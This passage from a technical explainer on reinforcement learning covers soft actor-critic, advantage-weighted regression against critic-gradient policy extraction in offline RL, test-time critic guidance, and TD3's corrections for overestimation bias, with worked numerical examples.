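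Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, combined a reparameterized policy with a replay buffer and a different objective. They revised the algorithm later that year in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. The objective adds a reward for randomness:

J = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy of the policy, the average of −log π(a|s) over actions drawn from it. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, H equals ln σ + 1.42, so doubling σ adds 0.69 regardless of the mean. The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth, and as α approaches zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one.

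**The critic** learns returns that include the future entropy bonuses. For a stored transition its target is

y = r + γ[ Q′(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

where Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic and a′ is a new draw from the current policy in the next state. (Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower value, a correction it shares with TD3.) In the earlier example, with a reward of −4 and a next value of −150, the target was −152.5. If α is 0.2 and the log-probability of a′ is −1.2, the bonus is 0.24 and the target rises to about −152.3.

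**The actor** minimises

E[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a) ], with a = μ(s) + σ(s) × ξ

averaged over states from the buffer and over fresh noise. For a plain Gaussian, log π at this action is −ln σ − ξ²/2 minus a constant, which does not contain the mean. The entropy term therefore leaves the derivative for the mean unchanged, and the direction of improvement for the spread becomes

ξ × ∇ₐQ(s,a) + α/σ

The second part always widens the policy, and does so more strongly the narrower the policy is.

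Minimising this loss brings the policy as close as its form allows to a distribution proportional to exp(Q/α), in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its predicted value. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that alternating between evaluating and improving the policy in this way converges to the best policy in its class, provided there are finitely many actions and each step is computed exactly. The neural network version only approximates this procedure.

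A Gaussian draw can take any value, but a motor's range is limited, so soft actor-critic passes the draw u through the function tanh, which squashes it to between −1 and 1, and corrects the log-probability for the compression. For the pendulum, the torque would be 2 tanh(u). Squashing also shrinks the gradient near a bound, so a given critic slope moves u only about a fifth as strongly at a torque of 1.8 as at zero. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) points out that maximising the entropy of an unbounded Gaussian often drives its spread to very large values. Squashing helps because entropy then rises with the spread only up to a point, after which it falls as the draws pile up at the two bounds.

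The temperature sets how much the entropy bonus counts relative to the return. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change which policy earns the highest return, but it makes the entropy bonus count for less. In experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, Haarnoja and colleagues found that small rewards left the policy nearly uniform, so it failed to exploit what it had learned. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck because it explored too little.

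The revised algorithm adjusts the temperature automatically. The engineer chooses a target for the average entropy, and after each step the algorithm changes α by

Δα = −λ(entropy − target)

with λ a small step size. If the policy has become too narrow, the temperature rises and randomness becomes more valuable. Because the target applies to an average over states, the policy can stay broad where actions matter little and narrow where one is clearly best.

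### Scored by the critic but never executed

Haarnoja and colleagues keep DDPG's division between executing actions and updating the networks from stored transitions, but soft actor-critic draws random actions from the same policy for both. For the stored transition with a torque of 1.2, the actor update uses only the state. It computes the policy's current mean of −0.3 and spread of 0.4, draws new noise, say −0.5, and gets a torque of −0.5. The algorithm updates the actor's weights using the critic's slope at −0.5, then discards the torque without applying it to the rod. The torque therefore earns no reward and never enters the buffer, and the critic never trains on it. SVG(0) would have used the slope at 1.2 instead.

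Soft actor-critic draws many more actions for its updates than it executes. With the published settings, it makes one update per environment step, on a minibatch of 256 transitions. Each update draws 256 actions for the actor loss and another 256 for the critic's targets. Over a million steps, the controller executes a million actions, while the critic evaluates 512 million drawn for updates.

Many of those draws will be close to actions the controller has executed, since the same policy chooses both. But the buffer holds the last million transitions, and the policy may have changed a great deal since the controller visited a given state. The controller may never visit that state again, in which case the drawn action is never tried there, however often the actor update follows the critic's slope at that action.

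Haarnoja and colleagues note that they could have minimised the same actor loss with the score-function estimator, but chose reparameterization for its lower variance. A score-function version would still draw actions that are never executed, because the critic alone would evaluate them.

### What the entropy term does

According to Haarnoja and colleagues, entropy in the actor loss stops the spread of the policy's actions from collapsing too early. Entropy in the critic's target encourages exploration by raising the value of states from which the policy can continue to act randomly. Both effects lead the controller to execute a wider range of torques, so the critic trains on a wider range of data, though the increase can be modest.

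The revised algorithm sets the entropy target to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −1 for a single torque. A Gaussian with that entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09 on the scale from −1 to 1, or 0.18 newton metres for the pendulum. In a state with a mean torque of zero and a typical standard deviation, a torque of 1.8 newton metres would be at least ten standard deviations away. The controller might well have executed such torques early in training, when its policy was broader, but it will not draw them by chance from a policy this narrow.

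The entropy term also penalises a policy that concentrates on a single peak of the critic. How broad the policy stays depends on the shape of that peak. If the critic's value falls off as (c/2) × distance², the two parts of the spread's update balance at

σ² = α/c

At a temperature of 0.2, a peak with c = 5 gives a spread of 0.2, and a sharper one with c = 80 gives 0.05. A sharp peak that the critic has produced by mistake narrows the policy as much as a real one of the same sharpness.

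Suppose the critic has two equally shaped peaks, at torques of −1 and 1.5, and the second is 0.2 higher. At a temperature of 0.2, the ideal distribution exp(Q/α) gives the second peak e, or about 2.7, times the probability of the first, so a policy with that distribution would regularly choose torques near both. A single bell curve cannot have two peaks. If it is centered at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the other peak is more than twelve standard deviations away, and the actions drawn around −1 give no information about it.

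The entropy bonus depends only on the policy's probabilities. Two torques that the policy draws with equal probability earn the same bonus, even if the buffer holds a thousand trials of one and none of the other. The bonus adds no evidence about the untried torque and does not lower the critic's value for it. A broader policy draws more actions, some outside the data support, and the critic assigns values to these too, but only executing them adds evidence about them.

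Experiments suggest that the entropy term helps mainly by adding stability. On a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, Haarnoja and colleagues compared five runs of soft actor-critic with five runs of a deterministic variant that resembled DDPG but kept two critics, and the deterministic runs varied far more. In the follow-up paper, a four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours and 400 episodes. It then climbed a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps, none of which it had encountered in training. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy maximisation for this robustness, but they did not test a robot trained without it.

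### Following the critic without old data

The critic gradient can also be used with fresh data, although DDPG and soft actor-critic both rely on replay buffers. In Abbeel and Schulman's pseudocode for SVG(0), which has no buffer, the policy acts for a number of steps, the actor follows the critic's slope at those steps, and the critic trains on the same batch. It is hard to train a good enough critic on so little data.

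Gurumurthy, Manchester and Kolter (2023), in *Practical Critic Gradient based Actor Critic for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by running thousands of simulations in parallel, so that each fresh batch covered many different states. Their method, CGAC, reached higher returns than PPO and soft actor-critic on all four of their tasks. On a muscle-driven humanoid with 152 action dimensions, it converged within one to two hours, while PPO had not converged after nine. But early in training CGAC was slower than PPO, which Gurumurthy and colleagues attribute to the poor gradients of a barely trained critic. They also let the temperature fall but never rise, reasoning that a rise in the middle of training could send the policy into regions outside the critic's support. In their tests this restriction gave more stable training and better final returns, though they did not measure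 the critic's errors in those regions.

*Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* introduces AVG, an algorithm that learns from each transition once and then discards it. The actor follows the critic's slope at the action the controller has just executed, so its update doesn't need to draw another action. Soft actor-critic, TD3 and PPO failed badly with a buffer of one transition, while AVG often matched the final performance of methods that use large batches. AVG also learned on two real robots, but it depends on careful scaling of inputs and errors.

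As in DDPG, an action's outcome affects the actor only through the critic. If a torque of 0.9 turns out badly but the critic's slope at 0.9 is still positive after training on the new transition, AVG raises the actor's mean torque, possibly toward torques larger than any the controller has applied in that state.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) returns to randomly drawn actions. Its algorithm, REPPO, trains the critic only on the latest batch, using targets that combine several steps of observed rewards with the critic's own estimate of later rewards. To update the actor, REPPO draws a new action in each recorded state, as soft actor-critic does. On 23 simulated control tasks, it took about as long as PPO to converge and achieved returns about 33 percent higher. About four in five REPPO runs reached a high score and never fell below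 it afterward, roughly 40 percentage points more than for PPO.

Voelcker and colleagues also tried the score-function estimator, using the critic's values to evaluate randomly drawn actions. This version, too, did much better than one that used PPO's objective with executed actions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a critic that can evaluate any action, whether or not the algorithm differentiates the critic.

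Unlike DDPG and soft actor-critic, REPPO limits how far the policy can move before it collects new data, because, as Voelcker and colleagues explain, the critic is accurate only on data that the previous policy covered. REPPO measures this movement as the KL divergence between the old and new policies. If the estimated divergence in a state exceeds a limit, the update in that state leaves out the critic and only reduces the divergence. For two Gaussians with the same spread σ, the divergence is (change in mean)²/(2σ²). With a limit of 0.1 and a spread of 0.4, the mean could move by about 0.18 per round. Moving the mean from 0.5 to 1.8 would take at least eight rounds, and after each one the controller would execute torques around the new mean and the critic would train on the results.

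## Reweighting tried actions and climbing the critic, compared on the same data

DDPG and soft actor-critic depart from REINFORCE in two ways: they take an action's score from a learned critic, and they differentiate that score instead of the log-probability. An algorithm can adopt a critic's scores without differentiating them, so the two choices form a table:

| | Score from observed returns | Score from a learned Q(s,a) |
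|---|---|---|
| **Score-function gradient** | REINFORCE, PPO | REPPO's score-function variant |
| **Critic gradient** | (none) | DDPG, soft actor-critic |

PPO belongs slightly to the right of REINFORCE because its advantage estimates mix observed rewards with a learned V(s). The lower left cell is empty because an observed return is a single number. The return from a torque of 0.9 has no slope with respect to torque, so we can't use it to tell how 0.95 would have done.

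The upper right cell complicates the claim that training reinforces only tried actions. Suppose the policy draws torques of 0.3 and 0.8 in a stored state, and the critic assigns them values of −151 and −149. With a baseline of −150, the update lowers the probability of 0.3 and raises that of 0.8, although the controller applied neither. The policy still has to draw an action before the update can raise its probability directly, so an action six standard deviations out remains almost as hard to find as before, though each draw now takes only a little computation. *OGPO* (2026), on fine-tuning control policies, describes a current algorithm of this kind, which learns a critic by bootstrapping, compares actions using the critic's values, and then applies a PPO-style update to them.

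Whether training can favour an untried action therefore depends not only on the type of gradient but also on whether the update scores actions in the data or new ones the policy has just drawn.

### Advantage-weighted regression

A method that uses only the actions in the data makes a good comparison. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, set out to reduce reinforcement learning to two ordinary regressions. Their algorithm, AWR, fits a network V(s) to the returns in a replay buffer, then trains the policy to imitate the buffer's actions, giving more weight to those that did better than V predicted. The policy maximises

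E[ exp( (G − V(s)) / β ) × log π(a|s) ]

averaged over stored states and executed actions, where G is the return that followed the action. The temperature β sets how selective the imitation is. An action that beat the average by 2β gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of an average one. All the weights are positive, so AWR never pushes the policy away from a bad action, as REINFORCE does. It just imitates that action very weakly.

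The exponential comes from a constrained problem. Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the greatest expected improvement over π_D, the policy that collected the data, while limiting the average KL divergence between the two. The solution is

π*(a|s) ∝ π_D(a|s) × exp( (G − V(s)) / β )

This formula multiplies by an action's probability in the data, so if π_D never takes an action, the ideal policy never takes it either, however good it might be. The corresponding ideal for soft actor-critic, exp(Q/α), has no such factor, so an action missing from the data can receive most of the probability if the critic's estimate for it is high enough.

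Reusing old data would normally require importance weights, the ratio of an action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that chose it. These ratios make the estimates noisier. Peng and colleagues instead treat the whole buffer as data from one mixed policy, and derive AWR as an improvement on that mixture. In practice, they blend the observed rewards with V's estimates to reduce noise, and cap AWR's weights because very large ones can make the gradients explode. Later algorithms often replace G with a critic's Q(s,a), but still evaluate it only at the stored action.

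### Three tried actions and a cliff

A problem with one state and one-dimensional actions shows how the methods differ. The controller has tried the actions −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and each reward equaled the action. The true reward keeps rising with the action up to 0.5 but is −1 for any larger action, a drop that can't be inferred from the three trials.

With a temperature β of 0.1, AWR gives the three actions weights of 0.14, 1 and 7.39. The best-fitting Gaussian has its mean at the weighted average of the actions, about 0.17. Repeating the regression gives the same answer. Lowering the temperature moves the mean closer to 0.2, but never past it.

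A critic that fits a straight line to the three trials gets Q(a) = a, which matches them exactly and has a slope of 1 everywhere. An actor that starts at 0 and takes steps of 0.1 along this slope reaches 0.3 after three steps, which is better than anything the controller has tried. After five steps it reaches 0.5, the best action. After seven it is at 0.7, where the critic predicts a reward of 0.7 but the true reward is −1. The slope is still 1 there, so without new data the actor keeps increasing its action.

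It would be easy to blame the critic gradient for this, but a score-function update can do the same. Take a Gaussian policy with a variance of 0.0267, which is the variance of the three actions, and apply the REINFORCE update to the same batch again and again. The gradient for the mean μ is the average of

(a − μ)/0.0267 × reward

over the three trials. The terms containing μ cancel because the rewards add up to zero, and what remains is 1, wherever the mean happens to be. Seven steps of 0.1 bring this policy to 0.7 as well. At that point the good action at 0.2 contributes −3.75, a pull back towards the data, but the bad action at −0.2 contributes 6.75, and this push strengthens as the mean moves away.

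REINFORCE's formula holds only for actions drawn from the current policy, so it is not meant for such use. Importance weights correct for the mismatch between the current policy and the one that drew the actions. As the mean moves away from −0.2, the weight on that action shrinks quickly, its push fades, and the mean stops at about 0.22. This is slightly beyond the best trial because the bad action still has some influence. PPO uses the same probability ratios but ignores any further gain once a ratio has changed by a set amount, usually 20 percent. With small steps, that would stop the mean at about 0.03 until the controller collected another batch.

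Executing new actions after every update also holds the policy back, because the controller soon tries some above 0.5 and receives −1. On average the mean settles at about 0.23, where one action in twenty exceeds 0.5 and those failures balance the upward pull. If the straight-line critic scores the new actions instead, the average gradient is 1 again and the mean keeps rising, even though the update is still a score-function gradient.

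Besides the form of the gradient, the outcomes of new trials can keep a policy near its data, and so can weights that shrink as the policy moves away from the old trials. AWR has these weights built in, while DDPG and soft actor-critic rely on new trials and need a substitute when those are impossible.

A common substitute is to add an imitation term, known as behavioural cloning (BC), to DDPG's actor objective. The actor then maximises

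Q(s,μ(s)) + κ log π(a|s)

where a is the stored action and κ sets the strength of the imitation. With the spread fixed at 1, the imitation term costs half the squared distance from each stored action. In the example, the critic's slope and the pull of the data balance at μ = 1/κ. A κ of 5 gives 0.2, the best action in the data. A κ of 2.5 gives 0.4, which is twice as good and out of AWR's reach. A κ of 1.5 gives 0.67, beyond the drop. The data and the critic are the same in all three cases, and only a trial could show which choice was right.

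### The same critics under both methods

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on a large scale in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They worked in offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm has a fixed dataset and cannot try its own actions, so no new experience corrects the critic's errors. They trained each critic without using a policy and then froze it, so that AWR and DDPG+BC, the method with the cloning term, could extract policies from identical critics. A third method, essentially best-of-N, draws up to 64 actions from a policy that imitates the data and executes the one the critic rates highest.

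The critics came from three algorithms. SARSA bootstraps from the next action in the dataset. IQL (implicit Q-learning) also uses only stored actions, but gives more weight to the better ones by fitting V(s) with a loss that can penalise underestimates up to nine times as heavily as overestimates. CRL (contrastive reinforcement learning) estimates how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. None of them trains on the value of an action drawn from the policy, so when DDPG+BC chooses an action outside the dataset, it relies on how the critic network generalises.

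Park and colleagues used eight simulated tasks with two kinds of critic for each, and varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately. In total they made 15,488 runs, with eight random seeds for every combination. DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, counting scores within five percent of the best as ties. Some of the averages were:

| Task and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best of N |
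|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, exploratory data (IQL) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running cheetah, exploratory data (SARSA) | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, varying goals (CRL) | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen (IQL) | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, fixed goal (IQL) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| One-legged hopper (IQL) | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm controlled from images (IQL) | 23 | 20 | 14 |

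AWR clearly won only on the image-based arm. The hopper was nearly a tie, and every method scored zero on the fixed-goal maze with a SARSA critic. DDPG+BC scored higher than AWR in 13 settings. Its largest leads were on the walker and the cheetah, whose datasets came from agents that explored without a task. Such data contains many different actions but few good examples to imitate. On the walker, AWR did poorly even at an inverse temperature of 100.

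In the maze with varying goals, more policy training data improved AWR at every temperature, while more critic training data made little difference. DDPG+BC with weak cloning showed the reverse. Park and colleagues conclude that AWR leaves much of the critic's information unused, and advise practitioners to "always use behavior-constrained policy gradient". Their evidence covers only continuous actions.

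They offer three explanations for AWR's weakness, and only one involves leaving the data. AWR's actions stay within the convex hull of the stored ones, the set of their weighted averages, while DDPG+BC can climb the critic and extrapolate to some degree. The exponential weights also let a few transitions dominate training, since one with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 with a weight of e². On the smallest maze dataset, AWR with a high inverse temperature overfitted badly. And because every weight is positive, a sufficiently flexible network can memorise all the stored actions, good and bad, and merely imitate the data. A method could avoid the last two problems and still choose only well-tried actions, so the gap between 99 and 191 does not measure the value of untried actions.

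For every combination of data sizes, Park and colleagues tried several temperatures or cloning weights and reported the one that performed best in the simulator. In the three-action example, this step would find 2.5 and reject 1.5. An engineer with no way to try the policy could not do this. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) calls this weight "a highly sensitive hyperparameter" in both AWR and critic-gradient methods, and notes that choosing it realistically requires a reliable offline test or a validation task.

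### Inside the hull but untried

The hull argument is correct for the mean of a Gaussian policy in a single state, because that mean is a weighted average of the executed actions with positive weights. But a mean inside the hull can still be far from every tried action. Suppose the rod hangs straight down and the data contains torques near −1.5 and near 1.5, both of which start a useful swing. With equal weights, AWR puts the mean at zero, an untried torque that leaves the rod hanging. The AWR update never evaluates the critic at zero, so even a critic that correctly gave zero a low value could not prevent this. If the critic has a peak near each cluster and a valley between them, a critic-gradient update from a torque of 0.1 would move the action towards 1.5, where there is data.

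The hull can also be very large. If the controller has applied both −2 and 2 in some state, the hull covers the motor's entire range. With 20 action dimensions, even a large dataset leaves most of its hull empty. So staying inside the hull is a weaker condition than staying within the data support.

A policy's random draws can also fall outside the hull. In the example with the drop at 0.5, a policy with its mean at 0.17 and the original spread of 0.16 would draw an action above 0.2 more than two times in five. When AWR runs online, it executes such draws and adds them to the buffer, so the hull grows. Offline, it has no new actions to add. In states that the data doesn't cover at all, AWR also depends on how its network generalises.

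Park and colleagues support their argument with a plot of the actions the two policies took on the walker task. AWR's actions cluster around the origin, while DDPG+BC's spread much more widely. However, the plot pools actions from many states and does not compare each one with the dataset's actions in similar states. The walker dataset is diverse enough that many of the actions far from the origin could be close to ones it contains. The wider spread is compatible with extrapolation but doesn't demonstrate it.

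### Later comparisons

A single bell curve can't imitate two clusters of actions, and much of the work since 2024 uses more flexible policies. A flow policy starts from random noise and moves it in small steps along a learned velocity field until it becomes an action, so different noise can lead to different clusters. Following a critic's slope back through all those steps is slow and unstable. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) avoids this by training two policies. The flow policy only imitates the data. The second policy maps the same noise to an action in one step and is trained to raise the critic's value while staying close to the flow policy's action for that noise.

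The paper compared this method, FQL, with variants that shared its code and network architecture but used the critic differently. Averaged over 50 tasks from the robotics benchmark OGBench, FQL scored about 44 percent and the AWR variant 16. A variant that passed the critic gradient back through every step of the flow scored 29. Much of the benefit therefore depended on how the gradient reached the policy. A variant that drew several imitated actions and took the one the critic scored highest averaged 30, but it beat FQL on two of the harder groups of tasks, scoring 25 percent against 17 on a large puzzle and 11 against 4 on a large maze for a humanoid.

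The critics differed between these methods, whereas the 2024 study used identical ones. The variant that chose among imitated actions trained its critic with IQL, which uses only stored actions. In the other three methods, the policy supplied the actions for its own critic's bootstrap targets, so a better policy could also have produced a better critic. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) made a closer comparison using a goal-reaching version of IQL, whose critic does not depend on the policy. For each method, they tested 64 settings of the learning rate and either the temperature (AWR) or the cloning weight (DDPG+BC). In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, the best setting succeeded 70 percent of the time with AWR and 82 percent with DDPG+BC, after almost the same number of training steps. The average over all settings was 34 percent for AWR and 56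 percent for DDPG+BC, so the lead in this maze did not depend on one lucky cloning weight. On a task of moving a cube, DDPG+BC had a higher best result than AWR, 92 percent against 77, but a lower average, 49 percent against 53.

The order reversed for QRL, an algorithm that learns distances between states. Its best success rate in the maze was 84 percent with AWR but 58 percent with DDPG+BC. QRL's critic does not take an action as input, so the actor could get a slope only through a separately learned model of how actions change the state. Töpperwien and colleagues think this indirectness probably explains the lower success rate.

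They also measured how unevenly AWR weights transitions. In the maze, the top five percent of transitions carried between 36 and 53 percent of the total weight with the IQL critic, depending on the cap, but only 9 to 12 percent with QRL. This supports the explanation that a few transitions can dominate AWR, though for CRL, more concentrated weights tended to precede higher success.

Another of their tests used the IQL critic to choose among actions taken from a policy that imitated the data. In the maze, even the best setting succeeded only 26 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for plain imitation. The critic evidently ranked some poor actions above good ones, even though the same type of critic had given DDPG+BC useful slopes.

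Researchers now choose between the methods partly by how much extrapolation they want. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses DDPG+BC for its high-level policy in manipulation tasks because it "allows for more extrapolation", and reports that it generally beat AWR. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses AWR to stay inside the hull and never query the value function at an action outside the data. Its method has no Q(s,a) in any case. It estimates an action's advantage as V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the state that followed, so it can only evaluate actions that were executed. The drawback is that a lucky transition makes the action before it look good.

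During offline training, *Value Flows* (2025) samples actions from a policy that imitates the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Once the policy can act and collect new data, the method switches to training a one-step policy with the critic's gradient, which makes it easier to adjust how closely the policy follows the old data.

Some methods combine the two approaches. In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an auxiliary policy moves each stored action to the nearby action with the highest critic value, and the final policy imitates the results with exponential weights. If the neighbourhood in the three-action example had a radius of 0.1, the targets would be −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the mean would settle at 0.27 instead of 0.17. The policy's update still has AWR's form, but its targets include an action the controller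 has never executed. The same is true of a variant that *OGPO* tests, where the regression imitates critic-weighted samples from a reference policy instead of stored actions.

### Steps along the critic at test time

The critic gradient can change an action without training the actor at all. Park and colleagues took policies that AWR had trained with IQL critics and, each time the policy chose an action, shifted it before execution:

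a ← a + η ∇ₐQ(s,a)

The controller executes the shifted action, but the critic stays frozen and is not trained on the result. This one-line change, called OPEX, improved performance on many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. AWR had evidently missed improvements that could be found using the critic. The step size ranged across tasks from 0.0003 in the kitchen to 1 on the walker and the cheetah, which again shows how much depends on knowing how far to trust the critic's slope.

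In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply the idea while a flow policy is still forming the action. Partway through, the action is mostly noise, and the critic was trained only on finished actions. Their method, QGF, therefore quickly estimates the finished action, computes the critic's slope there, and adds it to the flow's next step. On simulated manipulation tasks, QGF clearly outperformed a method that, like OPEX, applies gradient steps only to finished actions, and it roughly matched the best methods that train the policy against the critic. Choosing the best of 16 imitated actions did slightly better but required far more computation.

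More guidance from the critic improved results on most tasks up to a point, but beyond that it pushed actions outside the range covered by the data and performance fell. Zhou and colleagues also tested training either network on less data. A reference policy trained on a quarter of the dataset did nearly as well as one trained on all of it, but training the critic on a quarter made performance worse on some tasks, since the critic's slope can steer even a good starting action the wrong way.

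They also measured how far each method's actions lay from the nearest action in the dataset, which the plot of walker actions doesn't show. For comparison, they included an earlier method that takes the critic's slope at the noisy, unfinished action. It reached higher predicted values than any other method, including best-of-N selection, but its actions were also the farthest from the dataset, and it performed poorly.

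## Overestimated values and the corrections in TD3

An actor that follows a critic's slope moves towards actions with high predicted values. Some predictions are high because the action is good and others because the critic is wrong, and the slope is no guide to which. The critic therefore tends to overestimate the value of the action the actor chooses, even if the critic's errors average zero. Researchers call this overestimation bias. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), published in 2018, makes three changes to DDPG that reduce it.

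### From zero-mean error to bias

Take a problem with a single state, where the true value of an action a is −a². The best action is 0, and its value is 0. The critic's estimate is

Q(a) = −a² + e × a

where e is equally likely to be +0.4 or −0.4. At any fixed action the error averages zero. At a = 0.2, for example, the critic is 0.08 too high in one case and 0.08 too low in the other.

But the actor moves to the critic's peak, which is at 0.2 if e is +0.4 and at −0.2 if e is −0.4. At either peak the critic's value is 0.04 and the true value is −0.04, so the critic overestimates the chosen action by 0.08, and the true value is 0.04 lower than at 0. The actor always ends up on the side where the critic is too high, so the errors no longer cancel as they do at a fixed action. In general the overestimate is e²/2, so doubling the error quadruples the overestimate.

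The bias appears before the actor reaches the peak. Starting from 0, a single step of 0.1 times the slope moves the actor to 0.04 or −0.04, where the critic's estimate is 0.016 too high.

Thrun and Schwartz described the same effect in 1993 for Q-learning with a finite set of actions. That algorithm explicitly takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which on average is higher than the highest true value. It was less obvious that an actor taking small gradient steps would cause the same effect.

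### A proof for small steps

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it can. They start from one policy and consider two updates of equal length. One follows the gradient of the critic. The other follows the gradient of the true value function, which nobody knows during training. The argument has three parts:

1. If the step is small enough, the critic's value is at least as high for the critic-following policy as for the truth-following one, because the critic's gradient is the direction in which its own value rises fastest.
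2. For the same reason, the true value is at least as high for the truth-following policy as for the critic-following one.
3. By assumption, the critic does not underestimate the truth-following policy, on average over states.

Together these imply that the critic's value for the critic-following policy is at least its value for the truth-following policy. That value is at least the truth-following policy's true value, which is at least the critic-following policy's true value. So the critic's value for the policy it has just produced is at least that policy's true value.

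The one-state example shows the chain in numbers. Suppose e is +0.4, the actor starts at 0.1, and each step has length 0.05. The critic's slope there is +0.2 and the true slope is −0.2, so the two updates go in opposite directions:

| Update | New action | Critic's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the critic | 0.15 | 0.0375 | −0.0225 |
| Following the true value | 0.05 | 0.0175 | −0.0025 |

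If e is −0.4 instead, both updates lead to 0.05, where the critic's value of −0.0225 is too low, so the assumption in the third part fails. Averaged over the two cases, the critic's value is still 0.02 too high after the update.

The theorem is fairly weak. It covers a single small update, gives no size for the bias, and allows it to be zero. It also assumes that the critic is not too low at the start, so it does not show that every critic drifts upwards. Ordinary training does not make the two steps equally long, and for unequal steps Fujimoto and colleagues need the stricter condition that the critic is right on average for the current policy and for policies a little way along the true update. The proof does show that the bias can arise without picking the maximum, since a critic that is right on average can become too high simply because the actor has moved along its gradient.

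### How the bias feeds itself

To see whether this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and Walker2d, a two-legged one. During training, they compared the critic's average value over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes of the current policy, started from states in the replay buffer. On both tasks the critic's values were clearly too high. This fits Lillicrap and colleagues' finding that DDPG's estimates are less accurate on harder tasks.

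Bootstrapping can turn a tiny bias per update into a large one. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a critic trained this way learns the expected return plus the discounted sum of the amounts by which its values exceed their targets from that step on. If the excess is 0.08 at every step and γ is 0.99, the total overestimate is 0.08/(1 − 0.99), or 8.

The actor makes the overestimation worse. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of a torque of 1.8 at the bottom of the pendulum's swing by 10. Once the actor and the target actor have moved to 1.8, the targets for torques that lead to the bottom of the swing include most of that 10, and the actor begins to shift towards those torques too. If the controller executes the torque of 1.8, the observed reward and next state help correct the estimate, but the rest of the target still comes from the critic and may be too high for the same reason.

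One of their experiments separates the actor's effect on the value estimates from the critic's. They trained critics on Hopper with target networks that copied the trained weights at different speeds, including immediately, which is equivalent to having no target networks. When the policy was fixed, the values settled to similar levels at every speed, although they fluctuated more without target networks. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast-updating targets made the values diverge. The divergence therefore came from combining bootstrapping from a noisy critic with an actor that followed the critic's errors, not from the bootstrapping alone.

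### TD3's three changes

TD3 trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, each with its own target network. For a stored transition both critics have the same target:

y = r + γ min( Q₁′(s′,a′), Q₂′(s′,a′) ), with a′ = μ′(s′) + clipped noise

TD3 uses the lower of two critics' values in its target. This builds on double Q-learning, an older method that chooses an action with one value estimate and evaluates it with another. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, an action chosen because of an upward error in Q₁ is as likely as any other to have a downward error in Q₂. Double DQN, a popular version for discrete actions, saves computation by using the target network as the second estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this barely helps with an actor, because the policy changes so slowly that the network and its target copy remain nearly identical. Using two actors with separate critics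 worked better but still overestimated values. Taking the lower value ensures that the target is never higher than it would be with Q₁ alone.

In the one-state example, Q₂ has its own error, also +0.4 or −0.4. The actor follows Q₁ and ends at, say, 0.2, where Q₁ is 0.04. There, Q₂ is also 0.04 if it has the same error, and −0.12 if it has the opposite error. If the errors are independent, these cases are equally likely, and the minimum of Q₁ and Q₂ averages (0.04 − 0.12)/2 = −0.04, which is the true value. If the errors are always the same, the minimum stays at 0.04 and does not reduce the bias. If the errors match three times in four, the minimum averages 0, which removes half of the bias.

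It is therefore crucial that the two critics' errors be independent, but TD3 does little to make them so. Both critics train on the same minibatches towards the same targets and differ only in their random starting weights. A mistake that comes from the data can easily appear in both. For example, both may assign high values to a region that the controller has never tried, if any similar network would do the same.

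Taking the minimum also doesn't change the actor's choice in this example, because TD3's actor follows the slope of Q₁ only. It still goes to 0.2 and loses 0.04. The correction stops the inflated value from spreading to earlier states. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of soft actor-critic, in which the actor also follows the minimum. If the two critics' errors are opposite, the minimum is −a² − 0.4|a|, which peaks at 0, the best action. If the errors are equal, the actor still goes to 0.2 or −0.2.

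TD3's other two changes are simpler. One is to update the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce its errors before they affect the actor. A longer delay might reduce the errors further, but the actor would get too few updates in a training run of fixed length.

TD3 also adds noise to the target action, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit of 0.5 in either direction. Over many minibatches, the target reflects the critic's average value around μ′(s′) instead of its value at that one point. If the critic has a false bell-shaped peak with a height of 1 and a width (standard deviation) of 0.05, the noise reduces the peak's contribution to the target to about 0.24. A broad peak with the same height and a width of 0.5 still contributes about 0.93. Fujimoto and colleagues also expect the noise to favour safer actions, whose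 value stays high when the action changes slightly. The actor still follows the unsmoothed slope of Q₁, so it can climb a narrow false peak, even though less of the peak's height passes into the value estimates for earlier states.

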